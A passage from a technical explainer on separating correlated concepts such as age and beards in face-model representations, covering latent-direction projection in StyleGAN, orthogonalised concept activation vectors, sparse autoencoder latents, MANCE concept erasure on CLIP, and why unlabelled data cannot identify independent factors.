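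The correction is exact only if each attribute depends on a linear score. The SVMs were over 95% accurate on faces with clear attributes, but their accuracy on all the generated faces was 75.3% for age and 80.1% for eyeglasses. The evidence that projection worked is a set of example edits in which faces became older without becoming male and gained glasses without ageing.

### Where subtraction failed

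StyleGAN first converts its random input into a second list of numbers, called W, and draws the face from that. In W, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, even though it was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. Its projection onto the eyeglasses direction was therefore close to zero, and subtracting that projection changed almost nothing. They concluded that StyleGAN sometimes stores correlated attributes together as a single style.

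If attributes follow curves through W, a long step towards old age could add glasses even if it starts out perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. That direction describes the average difference between faces with and without glasses, and the step could still end in a region where most faces wear them.

Later studies had similar problems. Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, reported that glasses could still appear on ageing faces after projection. Pinnimty, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN*, removed mouth opening from a direction for facial weight, but the mouth still changed in a few cases. Both studies edited faces in W or an extended version of it, where Shen and colleagues had warned that projection may fail, so the results don't count against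 projection in a GAN's random input.

Han and colleagues suggest two causes of the mixing. The generator's training photographs showed many older people with glasses, and one fixed direction per attribute may be too simple. To address the second cause, they compute a direction for each face from how an attribute classifier responds to small changes. They combine it with the fixed direction and recompute it after every small step.

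To measure the trade-off, they plotted the share of faces that kept one attribute against the share in which the edit changed another. The average area under these curves, where 1 is perfect, was 0.866 with fixed directions and 0.903 with the best mixture. The 100 participants in a user study were satisfied with 69.7% of the new method's edits and 62.1% of InterFaceGAN's. Both methods used the same generator, so its training data can't explain the difference, and the fixed directions must have caused part of the problem.

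Yao, Newson and colleagues, in *Learning Non-Linear Disentangled Editing for StyleGAN*, replace the fixed direction with a small network that learns how to move each face. Its training penalises changes to other attributes, and weights each change by one minus the size of that attribute's correlation with the target. The researchers chose this rule so that the penalty would not block the intended edit, but it gives the least protection to the attributes that are hardest to separate from the target. In CelebA, where lipstick and heavy makeup have a correlation of 0.82, an edit to makeup would protect lipstick with a weight of only 0.18.

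### Fitting perpendicular directions together

Erogullari and colleagues correct many CAVs at once by adding a penalty for overlap:

loss = fitting loss + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each row of C is a CAV, so when the CAVs have length 1, CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular, and α sets its weight. Researchers can also give extra weight to chosen pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

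Erogullari and colleagues applied this to two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, which they had trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable body parts. In their version, 70% of the birds with a given beak type had the same type of tail, and the other 30% were split equally between two other tails. The first beak type's usual tail also appeared on 15% of the birds with other beaks. By the formula for averages, that beak's CAV would therefore include the tail's direction with a weight of 0.55 (0.70 − 0.15).

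After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were perpendicular or nearly so for both networks and both datasets. The researchers also measured AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. In most experiments, AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its original level. Among the CelebA concepts, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair".

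In a separate test on VGG16, α values between 0.0001 and 1 produced perpendicular CAVs and a slightly higher average AUROC than no penalty. Much larger values lowered AUROC drastically because the CAVs became perpendicular but no longer detected their concepts.

Low cosine similarities are not evidence that the cues have been separated, since the penalty forces them towards zero. AUROC is not much better as a test, because a mixed direction can score higher than a pure one on correlated images. Take the 1,000 faces from the earlier sections, with perpendicular cue directions and noise as large as the effect of a beard:

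| Direction | AUROC, all faces | AUROC, faces of the same age group |
|---|---|---|
| Pure beard | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Beard plus 0.4 age | 0.774 | 0.744 |

Age information in the mixed direction helps predict beards across all faces but adds only noise within an age group. The AUROC for "young" could therefore have fallen because the correction damaged the direction, or because it removed helpful cues such as grey hair. Comparing people who match on those cues would distinguish the two explanations.

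Steering provides more direct evidence. Erogullari and colleagues added a necktie CAV to the internal code of a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph and rebuilds it. The original CAV also added a moustache and eyeglasses, while the perpendicular CAV added the necktie with little change to either. They show this only in example images and don't measure how often it happens.

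They did measure the effect of removing a cue. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond faces in CelebA and 0.5% of the other faces, so that VGG16 would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The weight of the box in a timestamp CAV is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as the weight of age in the beard example.

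Subtracting the original timestamp CAV from the network's activations improved accuracy slightly on images with timestamps but lowered it sharply on clean ones. Subtracting the perpendicular CAV gave good accuracy on both. This is the strongest result in the study, because the researchers controlled both marks. But a timestamp and a box share no visible parts, so the network was unlikely to represent them along overlapping directions. Age and beards may be harder to separate.

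### When perpendicular is wrong

Projection is well justified in a GAN's input because the generator produces the image's attributes from that input. If the eyeglasses score depends only on the position along one direction, a step perpendicular to that direction can't change the score. A recognition network instead encodes cues from the image in its template. If its beard direction overlaps with its age direction, making the two perpendicular changes what the beard direction adds to a template.

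The next table shows how much age a beard direction adds per unit of beard after each correction. A correct steering direction adds none. "Correlated labels" refers to the 1,000 faces, and "overlap" means the network's own directions for age and beards have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

| Method | Correlated labels, no overlap | Unrelated labels, overlap | Correlated labels, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
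| Difference between averages | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Projection off the age CAV | −0.32 | −0.60 | −0.77 |
| Both CAVs turned apart equally | +0.04 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| Difference between averages, balanced sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third methods make the beard and age directions exactly perpendicular in every column. In the first column, projection overcorrects because the age CAV contains some of the beard direction. Adding a beard would then make the face younger instead of older. Turning both CAVs by the same angle, a simplified version of the overlap penalty, almost recovers the true direction. This works because the network's true directions are perpendicular and the two CAVs are mixed to a similar degree.

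In the second column, the original direction is already correct for steering, and both corrections make it worse. Projection gives the same direction as the classifier in the earlier example with this overlap. That direction is good for detecting beards but not for adding them.

Measuring the overlap is therefore safer than assuming there is none. Assuming that directions are perpendicular seems reasonable for the face generators that Doubinsky and colleagues tested with balanced samples, but not necessarily for face-recognition networks.

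### Balancing the images

A researcher can balance the 1,000 faces by discarding images until each combination of age and beard has 80 left. This removes age from the difference between averages but doubles the variance of that difference. Keeping every image and giving the four combinations equal total weight increases the variance by only about 15%, so reweighting is the better choice here.

Balancing also makes the result depend more on the rarest combination. Younger men's faces now make up half of the bearded average. If those 80 photographs show only four men and one always wears glasses, a quarter of the younger bearded faces will have glasses. Balancing one pair of cues can therefore introduce another that nobody labelled.

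New labels help most if they cover rare combinations. Younger bearded faces make up 8% of the example dataset, so finding 100 of them takes about 1,250 random photographs. Finding 100 blond men, who make up 1% of CelebA's training images, would take about 10,000. A classifier could suggest candidates, but it might miss the most unusual faces, which are often the most useful for separating cues, so people should also label some of the photographs it rejects. Retraining only the last layer of a network on images that include rare combinations can help considerably, as it did for O'Mahony and colleagues' hair-colour classifier.

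Matching is more precise than balancing if the dataset has photographs of the same man with and without a beard. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes whatever stays the same, including most of his identity, even if nobody has labelled it. But if the photographs were taken years apart, the difference will also include changes due to age. A researcher can reduce this effect by choosing photographs taken close together in time, or by including similar numbers of men who grew a beard and men who shaved one off.

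### Correcting a sparse autoencoder's latent

Balancing the training images helps less with an SAE than with a CAV. A CAV picks up age only if older faces are more common among bearded faces than among the others, but an SAE's sparsity penalty encourages merging two cues whenever they appear together. In the earlier example with two latents, equal numbers of older and younger bearded faces would only reduce the beard latent's lean towards age from about 4 degrees to about 3.

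A researcher can instead correct the latent after training by changing its reading direction so that it no longer responds to age. The threshold then has to change too. Take the latent that gives 0.6 for a beard and 0.4 for age, with a threshold of 0.6:

| | Younger, no beard | Younger, beard | Older, no beard | Older, beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value before threshold | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
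| Value after removing age | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Activation with threshold 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation with threshold 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The corrected latent never activates at the old threshold, but it detects beards at both ages if the threshold is lowered. If FaceMINT's "Older men, beards" is a latent of this kind, the corrected version with a lower threshold would activate on far more than one image in 1,000.

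Removing age from the direction doesn't work for a latent that responds only to the combination of beard and age, because it has no separate response to beards. The researcher would have to build a new beard detector instead.

### Measuring the damage to other attributes

Concept erasure instead changes embeddings so that a newly trained classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute, ideally while keeping the other attributes recoverable. In MANCE, Avitan and colleagues measure both outcomes on CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces, erasing each of the 40 attributes in turn.

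MANCE trains a small nonlinear classifier to detect the attribute and finds the change to each embedding that would most affect the classifier's output. It then moves the embedding a short distance along only the part of that change that follows the natural variation among nearby embeddings. It repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the classifier every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, first removes differences between the averages and the main differences in spread.

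For each erased attribute, the researchers checked accuracy on the five attributes most correlated with it and, separately, on the five least correlated. They set a limit on the average loss of accuracy and chose the round that erased the attribute most while staying within that limit. The table shows how many of the 40 attributes had any edit within the limit, and for how many of these the method reduced accuracy to within half a percentage point of always guessing the more common answer.

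| Allowed loss of accuracy | Most correlated: within limit | Most correlated: erased | Least correlated: within limit | Least correlated: erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19 | 15 | 39 | 35 |
| 3 points | 34 | 28 | 40 | 39 |
| 5 points | 38 | 33 | 40 | 40 |

Following the natural variation reduced the damage. A version that could move embeddings in any direction stayed within the one-point limit for only three attributes when tested against the attributes most correlated with each.

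How completely MANCE++ could erase "male" depended on which other attributes it had to preserve. It erased "male" completely with a loss of at most one point on the five least correlated attributes, such as "narrow eyes" and "blurry". For the five most correlated attributes, including lipstick and makeup, no edit met the one-point limit. Even with a limit of five points, a new classifier could still detect "male" with accuracy 37.3 points above the baseline.

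In CelebA, sex and wearing lipstick have a correlation of 0.80. If both labels were split evenly, knowing whether someone wears lipstick would be enough to guess their sex correctly 90% of the time. An edit that preserves lipstick on these images must therefore leave much of the information about sex, even if CLIP stores the two separately, so finding that information after the edit doesn't show that CLIP mixes them. To find out whether it does mix them, researchers would need to repeat the test on images in which lipstick is equally common among men and women.

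A method can also appear to separate two concepts when it hasn't. MANCE++ erased "no beard" while accuracy on attributes including goatees and sideburns fell by at most one point. But anyone with a goatee has a beard, so an embedding with no information about beards can't have any about goatees. The damage probably didn't show up in accuracy because goatees are rare, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right for most faces. Balanced accuracy would be a better measure.

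The tests were also small, with 300 images each, so a one-point loss across five attributes corresponds to 15 of 1,500 predictions. The researchers chose the best round using the same images they reported results on, which probably makes the figures slightly too favourable.

### What unlabelled images can't determine

The remedies above use labels, at least to decide which cues to separate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that even if the underlying factors are independent, no method can recover them from unlabelled data without additional assumptions about both the model and the data.

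A simple case shows why. Suppose every image depends on two independent factors, a and b, each with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. We can define two new factors:

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2.

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same distribution as a and b. Since a = (u + v) / √2 and b = (u − v) / √2, we can describe every image equally well with either pair. The images and their frequencies are the same under both descriptions, so the dataset gives us no basis for choosing a and b over u and v. But changing a alone changes both u and v.

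The theorem extends this to any independent factors with continuous distributions. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the proof. A second set of factors can generate the same images, and every new factor depends on all the old ones, so a representation that separates one set must mix the other. The theorem doesn't strictly cover yes-or-no labels such as "beard", but the same problem arises for graded properties such as age and beard length.

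Separation may still be possible in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that a method can use, but argues that researchers should state their assumptions. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that they apparently could not pick out the well-separated models without labels.

A model is identifiable if only one set of factors can explain the data, apart from changes to their order and scale. Several kinds of assumption can make this possible, each with some further technical conditions:

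| Assumption | Example with faces | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Factors are independent and add up linearly, and at most one has a bell-shaped distribution | Age and beards are unrelated, and each adds a fixed direction | Beards are more common among older men |
| Factors are independent once we know a second variable, such as identity, that changes their distributions | Beards and glasses vary separately within each man's photographs | A woman wears a bindi only with formal dress |
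| Pairs of images differ in only a few factors, and different pairs differ in different ones | A man before and after shaving | The same two cues always change together |
| Few factors are active in each image, in enough different combinations | Some faces have only a beard and others only glasses | Nearly every bearded face is also older |

SAEs rely on the last assumption. In the example with a and b, an image that contains only a needs one factor in the original description but two in the new one, so a sparsity penalty favours the original. But if a and b nearly always occur together, the penalty can favour a merged description.

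The assumption that factors are independent is especially doubtful for photographs. Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, note that real factors rarely vary independently. To study the consequences, they trained models on datasets built with correlated pairs of factors, then examined the representations and how well they generalised.

Such correlations are a problem for a method that requires its units to be independent. In the 1,000 faces, a unit that tracked only age and another that tracked only beards would be correlated too, so the method would have to reject the correct answer.

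In the most extreme case, every bearded face in the dataset is older and every older face has a beard. The two labels are identical, and so are their CAVs. Projecting one CAV off the other leaves nothing, and a penalty on their overlap would push them apart in arbitrary directions. Balancing can't help either, because there are no younger bearded faces or older beardless ones to give more weight to. If beards and age each add a direction to the embedding, the photographs determine only the sum of those directions, and any division of it between "beard" and "older" fits the photographs equally well.

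Separating a mixed direction into its parts requires images from outside the dataset, such as photographs of younger men with beards or edited versions of existing photographs. A feature will give a definite response to these images, but training never tested the network on that combination of cues. Two networks trained on the same photographs could therefore respond differently, so the answer for one might not apply to the other.
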